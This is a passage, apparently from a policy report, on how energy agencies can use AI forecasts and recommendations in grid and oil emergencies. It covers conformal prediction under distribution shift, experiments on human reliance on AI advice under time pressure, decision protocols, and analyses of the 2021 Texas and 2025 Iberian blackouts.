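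The agency also needs to know when the model abstains. A model that abstains in only 1% of hours could still do so in every hour when the grid is close to collapse, so the agency has to measure the rate separately for emergencies. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when the model abstains. Lawal and colleagues list a cautious default, an extra safety margin, human review or a new measurement. A control room with four minutes left may have time only for the first two.

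### Put a range around each forecast

When the model does answer, it can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to add such intervals to any model. Here is how it works for an invented forecast of peak electricity demand:

1. Train the model, but keep nine past cases out of its training.
2. Forecast those nine cases and sort the errors by size. Suppose they are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 90, 120 and 200 megawatts (MW).
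3. For an 80% interval, multiply 0.8 by the number of cases plus one. The result is 8, so take the eighth-smallest error, 120 MW.
4. Add that error to the new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 5,000 MW becomes a range from 4,880 to 5,120 MW.

The new case will bring a tenth error. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank by size. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so no larger than 120 MW. This holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wider.

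The method needs at least 19 past cases for a 95% interval, 99 for a 99% interval and 999 for a 99.9% interval. Six oil releases could support at most an 86% interval. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If storms make up less than 5% of hours, a 95% interval could be wrong in every storm and still meet the guarantee.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new case no longer arises under the same conditions as the old ones. If a heatwave doubled the model's errors, only five of the nine would be 120 MW or less, so the 80% interval would be right about 56% of the time. Under a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), the guaranteed share falls by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. A distance of 0.3 reduces a 95%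 guarantee to 65%. If the old and new conditions have nothing in common, the distance is 1 and no guarantee remains.

Lawal and colleagues saw losses of this size in practice. On all seven of their engineering datasets, conformal 95% intervals contained at least 94.6% of true values when the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data. Under severe shift, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave an answer, conformal or not, contained on average between 40% and 75% of true values, depending on the method. Tuning the models on the old data did not consistently improve the results.

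The team also found that the guarantee was lost when readings from the same jet engine appeared both in the training data and among the cases that set the interval. The intervals became 10% to 30% narrower, which would have looked more impressive to a buyer, but they missed the true value more often on new engines. The cases that set an interval therefore have to be whole events or whole machines, as test cases do.

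Researchers have tried to repair conformal prediction for shifted conditions by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present. Lawal and colleagues found that, when the old and new conditions still overlapped, this method raised coverage in the worst-served group of cases from 83% to 92%, averaged over six datasets, but abstained on about a quarter of all cases. It abstains because the weighting reduces the effective number of past cases. If one of ten cases has a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the ten are worth about 3.3 equally weighted cases.

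*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives limits on the loss of coverage from the distance between old and new errors, and uses those limits to choose weights that reduce the loss. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use a model's own guesses in place of outcomes that nobody has recorded yet. This reduced the loss of coverage on three standard image datasets, but the model had to give longer lists of possible answers.

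These repairs are promising for gradual change, but all three need a batch of inputs from the new conditions, which an agency won't have in the first hour of a crisis. Other methods adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. They suit electricity demand, which operators can check every hour, but not oil releases, which happen years apart.

### The standard set by the national laboratories

In December 2023, about 100 specialists in AI and energy met at Argonne National Laboratory to discuss what the Department of Energy would need from AI. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy*, Argonne's 2024 report on the meeting, states that a good score on a set of tests is "not the endgame". It calls for methods that are provably correct, with known conditions under which they will fail. It also calls for people to understand the methods well enough to trust them, and for a workforce that can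 diagnose and correct problems.

For the automatic operation of grids and reactors, the report favors a system that is "80% accurate 99% of the time" over one that is 99% accurate 80% of the time and 50% accurate the rest of the time. The favored system is less accurate on average, at about 80% compared with 89%. Neither would be fit to run a reactor alone, so the comparison makes sense as a preference for predictable performance, not as a specification.

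That preference depends on nobody knowing when the second system will fail. If operators knew, they would use it for the 80% of the time when it is nearly always right and rely on something else for the rest. Knowing the conditions under which a system fails is therefore very important, and a reliable way for it to abstain could be worth more than a few extra points of accuracy.

A requirement of "99% of the time" is also weak if it refers to hours. In the grid example, a collapse threatens in 0.01% of hours, so a system could meet the requirement and still fail in all of those hours. An agency would do better to require adequate performance in 99% of emergencies. But demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take 299 independent emergencies without a failure, far more than the 28 dates in the outage study.

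No method described here meets the laboratories' standard for rare events. The proof behind conformal prediction holds only under clearly stated conditions, and the air-sensor test shows that users may not notice when those conditions fail. The DECIDE workshop, a March 2025 meeting of researchers, companies and federal officials, still listed performance guarantees for AI and fast ways to quantify uncertainty as subjects for research. Argonne National Laboratory recommends that control systems return to safe behaviour and call for a person when they meet conditions they were not designed for.

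An agency can get close to the standard for a narrow, routine task. Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand, for example, produce thousands of outcomes to check over time. Operators can stop using the model when the temperature leaves the tested range and fall back on an older method. An agency would have no such record of outcomes for the first closure of a major oil route.

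## Dividing the decision between people and AI when time is short

When an AI model has no track record in the kind of emergency at hand, an agency usually relies on a person who can refuse the model's suggestion. Human control means that the decision-maker has the authority, information and time to refuse, but someone with all three can still choose badly. The agency wants appropriate reliance, which means following an AI suggestion when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have looked for ways to achieve this in experiments with logic puzzles, medical images and pictures of aircraft, many of them under time pressure.

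### When a human check helps

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in a share a of cases. A person reviews its answers, corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share w of the right ones. The two together do better than the AI alone only if

(1 − a) × r > a × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects a share r of the AI's wrong answers and changes a share w of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, review improves accuracy only when r is more than 2.3 times w. If the AI is right 95% of the time, r has to be more than 19 times w. The same reviewer can therefore make a mediocre system more accurate and a good one less accurate.

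In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, while adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 when the person was stronger.

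Two tasks from one of those experiments show how large the difference can be. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, 17 points above the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI on it.

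An agency often doesn't know whether its staff or its AI system handles rare emergencies better. It can find out only by running simulated emergencies with the staff alone, the AI alone and both together. The published averages can't replace these simulations, because results varied widely between experiments and the researchers did not compare experiments by time pressure.

### Who answers first

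In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior but effective one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. With half marks for inferior medicines, the AI alone scored 0.70 out of 1.

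In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. Some worked with a clock that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and 20 seconds for a revision, but they could overrun it without penalty, so it created pressure but not a real deadline. "Bad advice" in the table means a wrong or inferior recommendation.

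| Arrangement | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 | – | – |
| AI answers first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Person answers first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first followed bad advice 59% of the time. Having people answer before seeing the advice reduced this to 44% but took 14 seconds longer. The small difference in scores between the two approaches could be due to chance, and Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first is the better tradeoff when time is short. That is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are spread evenly across cases. An agency whose AI system tends to fail in the worst emergencies should care more about how often staff follow bad advice than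 about the average score.

In the invented grid example, engineers cleared 90% of false alarms in their ten-minute check. Suppose they confirmed 90% of real threats but accepted 59% of false alarms, the rate at which puzzle-solvers who saw the AI's answer first accepted bad advice. Waiting for the check would then save about $0.5 million per alarm compared with cutting power at once, down from $5.4 million. If they accepted 44% of false alarms, it would save about $2 million. All three figures account for one in ten real collapses happening before the check is finished. Alien puzzles are a poor guide to how often engineers would accept false alarms, but a check is worth much less if the people doing it start from the AI's answer.

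An agency that makes its staff answer before they see the AI's advice protects them from bad advice, but they will also miss some good advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by other teams. In one, people who saw an AI prediction at the start moved further from it, towards their own knowledge, when they had more time. In the other, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, and those with less time to revise usually relied on it less. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever answer came first.

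Not every experiment found that time pressure changed behaviour. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Time pressure did not significantly increase their reliance on bad advice when the AI answered first. One reason may be that people kept hurrying in untimed blocks after completing timed ones. If operators do the same, constant high-speed drills could teach them to rush decisions that allow more time.

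Evidence from trained staff is also mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI estimate, and sometimes with a limit of 10 seconds. They measured the weight on advice, which is 0 if people ignore the AI and 1 if they fully adopt its answer. It rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. If a person's own estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, that rise would move the person's final answer from about 50% to 51%.

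The participants abandoned 38 correct judgements because of wrong advice and corrected 29 errors with the AI's help. Time pressure had no significant overall effect on accuracy. The gains from relying a little more on good advice may have offset the losses from relying a little more on bad advice. With only 28 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest loss in accuracy.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, examines a different problem using estimates from what appear to be the same 28 people. When the AI's estimate matched a mistake participants had already made alone, they tended to stay closer to the AI's answer. Agreement also made people more confident. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall. An operator who answers first and then sees the AI agree may therefore become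 more confident even when both are wrong.

### Recommending an action or assembling the facts

An AI system can collect the relevant readings on one screen and leave the conclusion to the operator. This should make automation bias less likely because there is no recommendation to copy.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs in an experiment with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians. Each participant heard spoken reports on 12 simulated injured children. The reports lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and participants then had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support, in others a display gathered the facts as they came in, and in the rest the display also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations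 wrong.

When the AI showed both facts and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). When it showed only facts, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the display may have made no difference. The direct comparison between the two designs was also inconclusive. The experiment is therefore evidence that recommendations can help trained people in a hurry, but it does not show that they help more than a good display of facts.

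It is also unclear why the recommendations helped. Participants did not do significantly worse when the recommendation was wrong, which would be surprising if they had improved by following it. They changed 15 wrong answers to right ones after seeing a correct recommendation, but only two right answers to wrong ones after seeing an incorrect one. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a late recommendation often made people stop and re-examine a choice they had already made. For about a third of the decisions, the recommendation came too late to prompt this because the participant had already answered and moved on.

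Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that a person name the options and the AI supply evidence for and against each of them without picking one. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on a single answer, and that experts decide better when they look for evidence against the option they prefer. The paper does not test this argument. Neither does the trauma experiment, because its display gathered facts without presenting them as evidence for or against any option. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, a description that fits an oil release much better than a grid alarm.

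### Explanations can make bad advice more convincing

Many buyers ask for AI systems that explain themselves, believing that users who see the reasons can spot the bad ones. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants and no time limit. Participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

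None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People who read a neutral explanation followed the predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only after the full explanation had appeared, so the delay in a control room would be longer.

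*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. After answering, they saw an AI verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. Those who also read a justification written by ChatGPT were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the verdict or saw the review with the influential words highlighted.

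It is unclear why the two experiments disagree. Haduong and Smith's participants had more room to improve, because people can barely tell these reviews apart unaided. They had also committed to an answer before they read anything. ChatGPT had written a justification for whichever verdict it was given. Perhaps its arguments for wrong verdicts were weaker and readers noticed, though neither team tested this. Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

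Haduong and Smith's result under time pressure matters more for urgent decisions. When participants had only 30 seconds to earn their bonus, those with ChatGPT's justifications became significantly worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. They took about 20 seconds on average, so they seem to have rushed more than they had to. An agency shouldn't count on written justifications to protect an operator who has no time to examine them.

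A short statement of uncertainty may be more useful, because an operator can read a probability or a range at a glance. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which showing uncertainty led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence.

### High stakes and a little knowledge

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that people spent longer on AI advice when a mistake would be serious, but did not use it better. Working without a time limit, his 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks, with help from an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group was told that the disease was mild and that poor work could cost them a £1.50 bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening and that they could lose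 £4.50.

The high-stakes group took longer over each case and accepted wrong advice more often, without becoming more accurate overall. In the low-stakes group, participants who had answered correctly on their own were more likely to keep their answer despite wrong advice when they thought for longer. That link nearly disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because doing so spreads the responsibility. This is one small experiment, and the £4.50 at stake is far less serious than a blackout, but it gives officials reason to doubt that extra time alone will fix overreliance in important decisions.

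Knowledge of AI also has a complicated effect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

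Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge made people overconfident in AI. But the rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they can't show on their own whether the people with the most background were more discerning or just more stubborn.

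The results still suggest that short training courses could take staff from knowing little about AI to knowing just enough to be overconfident. Warning labels may not help much either. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had been tested extensively and others that it was still being tested and trained. Participants who were given the reassuring description changed their answers more often, but the difference was less than two percentage points.

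Agencies could instead look at how each operator behaves. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from a person's first ten minutes of puzzles whether that person would rely too much on bad advice in the next ten. When people prone to overreliance answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure rose from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way and worked faster when they saw the AI's suggestion first. A simulator session with some deliberately wrong suggestions could show which operators need to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

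### Who may override the AI

None of these experiments compared different rules about who can overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI each a fixed part of the task. Those showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be a loss. Giving a person the final decision may be right for reasons of accountability, but these experiments have not shown that it works better than the alternatives.

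Formal authority to refuse a recommendation may also mean little in practice if people are afraid to use it. Clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that if they went against a recommendation, colleagues would distrust them or they could face legal consequences. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real case, but admitted having no idea how accurate it was. If people have to justify their choice only when they overrule the system, following it is safer for their careers, whatever the evidence shows.

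Habits can have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, in which three people died. Errors in its automated tracking and identification of aircraft set off a chain of human and machine failures, and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made those failures worse. An agency therefore has to set the system's default action as carefully as it decides who may intervene.

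### How far the participants resemble operators

None of these experiments involved grid operators or duty officers at a warning centre. Most participants were members of the public who worked alone on an unfamiliar task after practising it for a few minutes. Experienced operators know their grid, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people who are more skilled than the AI gain from working with it. But skill comes from practice, and an operator who has never seen a grid collapse may be closer to a novice at handling one than their years of service suggest.

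The AI systems in the experiments also made mistakes every few minutes, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Operators who face rare events get few such chances and may trust a tool too much, or ignore it if its alarms are nearly always false, as in the grid example. The frequency of advice may also matter. When Swaroop and colleagues used no clock, people relied more on early advice if they received it for only some of the puzzles.

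Emergency clinicians are the closest match to staff in these agencies, because their training prepares them to act quickly on incomplete information. Pathologists know their task well, but judging a single image in ten seconds is very different from watching a grid change from minute to minute. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't extend to a commander who must judge whether satellite data show a nuclear attack.

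Some effects, such as the tendency to favor whichever answer came first, have the same direction in several tasks. An agency can reasonably base a design on that direction, but it would have to measure the size of the effects with its own staff.

### An arrangement for ten minutes

Each of the following steps is based on a finding, but no experiment has tested them together. They suit an alarm that leaves about ten minutes to act. An operator who has already taken a reversible precaution can also use them to decide whether to keep it in place.

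1. Months ahead, the agency runs simulated emergencies with staff alone, AI alone and both together, and plants some wrong suggestions. It gives the operator discretion to overrule the AI where the operator's judgement improves results. Where it makes them worse, the agency sets narrow grounds for refusal, such as a failed sensor. This follows from Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that pairs gain when the person is stronger and lose when the AI is.
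2. In the first two minutes, the operator looks at the readings and enters a provisional choice before the AI's recommendation appears. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, this step cut the following of bad advice from 59% to 44% at a cost of 14 seconds.
3. The recommendation then appears automatically, with a probability or range and no persuasive text. Mastrianni and colleagues' clinicians missed a third of the recommendations because they had moved on, and Haduong and Smith's participants used explanations less well under a time limit.
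4. A colleague who has seen neither answer checks the alarm against a different source of data. Rosbach and colleagues found that people hold on to their mistakes more firmly when the AI repeats them, so agreement between the operator and the AI is not enough.
5. By the eighth minute, the operator decides. If nobody has, the control room takes the reversible action that the agency chose in advance. The Patriot accidents show the danger of letting habit set the default.

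### An arrangement for two days

With two days, as ministers might have before an oil release, the agency can afford to keep people and AI apart for longer.

1. On the first morning, advisers separately write down the options, their preferred choice and its chance of success. None of them has seen the AI's view, so it can't become the starting point for all of them.
2. The AI system assembles the facts and sets out evidence for and against every option on the list, without ranking them. This is Miller's proposal. Because nobody has shown that it works better than a recommendation, the agency should try it in an exercise first.
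3. In the afternoon, a second group receives the AI's own recommendation and has the job of finding what is wrong with it. Johnson's participants thought for longer when the stakes were high and still accepted more wrong advice, so the extra time needs a definite task.
4. Overnight, the AI drafts the briefing paper in a neutral style and staff check each claim against its source. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did relatively better together when they created something than when they chose between options, although the gain over the better of the two alone was not statistically significant.
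5. On the second day, the official decides and records the reasons, whether the decision follows the AI or not. Requiring reasons in both cases removes the penalty that the clinicians feared for disagreeing.

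## Acting on AI suggestions in a grid emergency

In a grid emergency, automatic equipment reacts within seconds, operators have minutes, and DOE has days. An AI system could help with any of these decisions, but it would need different abilities for each.

A grid's frequency stays steady only while generation matches demand. If frequency drops to a set level, relays disconnect blocks of customers. If it keeps falling, power plants disconnect to protect their machinery. Nobody has time to consider a suggestion while this happens, so AI can contribute only beforehand, for instance by helping engineers choose the relay settings.

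When a US grid operator has minutes to act, it works through a series of alerts, the last of which allows it to order utilities to cut customers off. Weather and demand forecasts help the operator anticipate a shortage. A power-flow model calculates the voltage at each point of the network and the power on each line. Operators use it for contingency screening, in which they remove a line or plant from the model and check whether the rest of the grid would keep working. A surrogate model does this faster but less exactly. Other tools recommend which equipment to switch on or off, and language models can search procedures or summarise large numbers of alarms.

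Two recent emergencies, in Texas and in Spain and Portugal, suggest where such tools would have made a difference.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came within minutes of a total blackout early on 15 February 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards, investigated jointly and found that extreme cold had shut down power plants and the gas supplies that fed many of them.

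ERCOT began ordering power cuts at about 1:20 a.m. Half an hour later, frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, a level at which plants could disconnect after nine minutes. It stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds before further cuts brought it back up. At the worst point, ERCOT had cut off about 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days, and at least 210 died.

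During those four minutes the operators could see the frequency, knew what it meant and had an effective remedy. An AI recommendation to cut demand would have been correct, but the operators were already doing that.

A better model could have helped more in the months and days before the emergency. ERCOT's seasonal assessment had put extreme winter demand at about 67,000 MW, but it later estimated that demand would have reached about 77,000 MW without the power cuts. A more accurate demand forecast would have revealed part of the danger. But investigators found that about four in five of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the lower limit stated by the plant's owner. Even with a perfect weather forecast, a model using those limits would have predicted that these plants would keep running.

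The cuts also shut off some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants, because utilities did not have it on their lists of critical customers. A tool that chose circuits only by how many megawatts they would save could have made the same mistake more quickly. To prevent it, somebody had to find out before the storm which circuits supplied power to the gas system.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

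Operators in Texas could see the danger for half an hour before the worst moment, while the voltages on operators' screens in Spain were within the permitted range until the last minute.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and parts of Spain waited 16 hours for electricity to return, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the causes. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

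Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy on average. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Operators can connect large coils called shunt reactors to do this, and power plants can absorb it too. Most Spanish wind and solar plants worked at a fixed power factor, so when they generated less, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

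The timetable below draws on the Spanish government's inquiry and the ENTSO-E panel. The main network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV.

| Time | Condition of the grid | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate; voltage dips below 390 kV in places | Operators disconnect four reactors to raise it |
| 12:16–12:24 | Oscillations return, with more low voltages | Operators disconnect four more reactors, reduce exports and reconnect lines |
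| 12:26–12:28 | Voltage has risen but is within limits | Operators connect five reactors |
| 12:30 | Voltage is 410–420 kV and falling | |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage climbs about 15 kV at one substation | Manual switching is too slow |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | Three groups of plants, producing about 2,000 MW, disconnect | |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Relays cut off customers automatically |

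Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Some had protection set to trip at voltages the rules required them to withstand. In the final seconds, frequency took less than a second and a half to fall through all six levels at which relays cut off customers.

Those cuts could not stop the collapse, because the grid's underlying problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Disconnecting customers saved the Texas grid, but it would have been the wrong response in Spain at 12:32, and an AI system trained only on power shortages might well have recommended it.

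### What a better model could have changed in Spain

By 12:32 it would almost certainly have been too late for a recommendation to help. The first large group of plants disconnected 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at that point, and that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to do so manually. Automatic switching might have helped, but an operator given a recommendation would still have had to read it, judge it and carry it out within a minute.

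A switching tool would have had a better chance of helping ten minutes earlier. Operators had disconnected eight shunt reactors while voltages were low, and five were still disconnected when the voltage began to climb. A model that predicted the rise could have advised operators to reconnect more of them. The operators would have had some reason to refuse, though, since at 12:30 the voltage was within limits and falling.

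One of the power plants scheduled to help control the voltage in the south-west had broken down the evening before. During the oscillations, the operator asked another plant to replace it, but that plant expected to connect at 15:00 at the earliest, about two and a half hours later. Even if a model had warned at noon of a dangerous voltage, the plant would have connected about two hours after the collapse.

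The best opportunity was on the previous day, when the operator, Red Eléctrica, chose which plants had to run. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its calculations always assume that every plant meets its legal duties on voltage control, but several did not. According to POWER Magazine, some large conventional generators supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty. Doing the same calculation faster would not have corrected the false assumption, but a slower calculation that used each plant's actual record might have led the operator to schedule more plants.

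There were warnings before the blackout on 28 April. According to testimony to the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house of parliament, plants that disconnected because of high voltage on 22 April did so again in the first seconds of the collapse. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, researchers at Comillas university in Madrid, proposed a measure of voltage control and applied it to 22, 24 and 28 April and 5 May. They concluded that voltages had been unstable before the 28th and from 9:00 that day. But they designed the measure after the blackout, and four days are far too few to show how often it would raise a false alarm. An operator would need to see its results for every day over several years.

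Some of the missing information did not exist anywhere. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, most of them rooftop solar panels. Operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what plants were supplying. If protection settings were never recorded, an AI model cannot make up for their absence.

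A model could also have monitored the wrong quantity, such as inertia, the energy in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the expert panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with Europe's, so a well-calibrated alarm for low inertia would have given operators little information about the danger they faced. Many commentators nevertheless blamed the blackout on too little inertia. Red Eléctrica replied that inertia across the system had been above ENTSO-E's recommended level, while Rouco and colleagues calculated that it was below that level in the south and centre. Both can be true because Red Eléctrica's figure covers the whole system.

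Investigators still disagree about the measures taken against the oscillations. ENTSO-E considers the measures successful, though they raised the voltage as a side effect. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, estimated that the oscillations had almost no natural tendency to die down and inferred that the measures were relatively ineffective. One measure fixed the power flowing through a direct-current cable to France. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema* presents simulations in which the grid collapses whether or not that power is fixed. The simulations are useful evidence, but Red Eléctrica is defending its own decisions.

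The large utilities also defend themselves. Their association, Aelec, blames Red Eléctrica for ignoring repeated alerts and for running the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning machines, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). A developer who used either side's account to label training data would build that side's position into the model.

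A better model might have prevented the blackout, most plausibly by leading Red Eléctrica to schedule more voltage control on 27 April. But the main remedy did not require AI. EPRI (2025) noted that Spanish rules had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but the operator had not used that capability. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the operator had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to provide the service, about 46% of those that could.

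Restoring power after a collapse is a separate problem with even less data. Spain's competition regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). An AI system that recommended an order for restarting plants would rely on plans that may not work as written.

### When DOE has days to decide

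On 14 February 2021, as power plants in Texas began to fail, ERCOT, the operator responsible for the grid, asked DOE for an order under section 202(c) to let plants exceed their pollution limits. DOE granted it the same day. ERCOT had identified a shortage that was hours away, and the order lasted only a few days.

The case for a more recent order was much weaker. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered it to remain available for 90 days. Neither the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, nor the regional operator, MISO, had asked for this. DOE renewed the order in August and again in November.

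As evidence, DOE cited NERC's summer assessment, which rated MISO at elevated risk of a shortage in unusually demanding conditions. It also cited a sharp rise in the summer price at MISO's latest capacity auction, where companies bid to have plants available. Michigan's attorney general and several environmental groups objected that the same auction had secured enough capacity for the summer. They argued that an elevated risk in such conditions is not an emergency, and they asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the order.

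A decision based on an action threshold requires the probability that customers would lose power without the plant, and neither piece of evidence gives it. The plant's cost gives some idea of how high that probability would have to be. By the end of September 2025, running Campbell had cost about $80 million more than the plant earned. At MISO's value of $10,000 for each undelivered megawatt-hour (MWh), the plant would have had to prevent 8,000 MWh of power cuts on average to justify that cost, or nearly six hours of its full output of about 1,400 MW. MISO plans its supply so that a shortage should occur on about one day in ten years.

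That calculation makes the order look expensive, but it may understate the benefit. The $10,000 figure is a low-end estimate, and MISO's planning models could underestimate the chance that many plants fail together, as happened in Texas. An AI forecast could be useful here because DOE has days to examine it and MISO has years of data on hourly demand and plant failures to test it against. The forecast should estimate how many MWh customers would lose with and without the plant, and give a range for each. It could not establish how close a shortage has to be to count as an emergency under the law.

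Language models could help draft such an order within hours, but the draft could be one-sided. MISO's auction results supported both sides because they showed that supply was adequate but getting tighter. A model asked to write the case for an order will tend to mention the tightening and leave out that supply was adequate. Before the secretary signs, staff could have the model write the case against the order from the same documents.

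### What the speed claims measure

The national laboratories advertise their grid models mostly by speed. According to MeriTalk (2026), Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said on 18 November 2026 that a new AI model had, in demonstration projects, done computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can now. Some of the gain may come from the laboratory having better computers than the utilities. To isolate the effect of the AI, Argonne would have to run the model and a good conventional solver on the same cases and hardware.

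Brookhaven National Laboratory's claim concerns a different task, finding places where large new users, such as data centres, could connect to the grid. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the work, said the lab's GridSearch system had achieved speed-ups of up to 1,000-fold and cut studies from months to minutes, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. The two figures don't quite match, since a thousandth of three months is about two hours. A faster solver also does not shorten the data collection, waiting and review that make up much of a conventional study.

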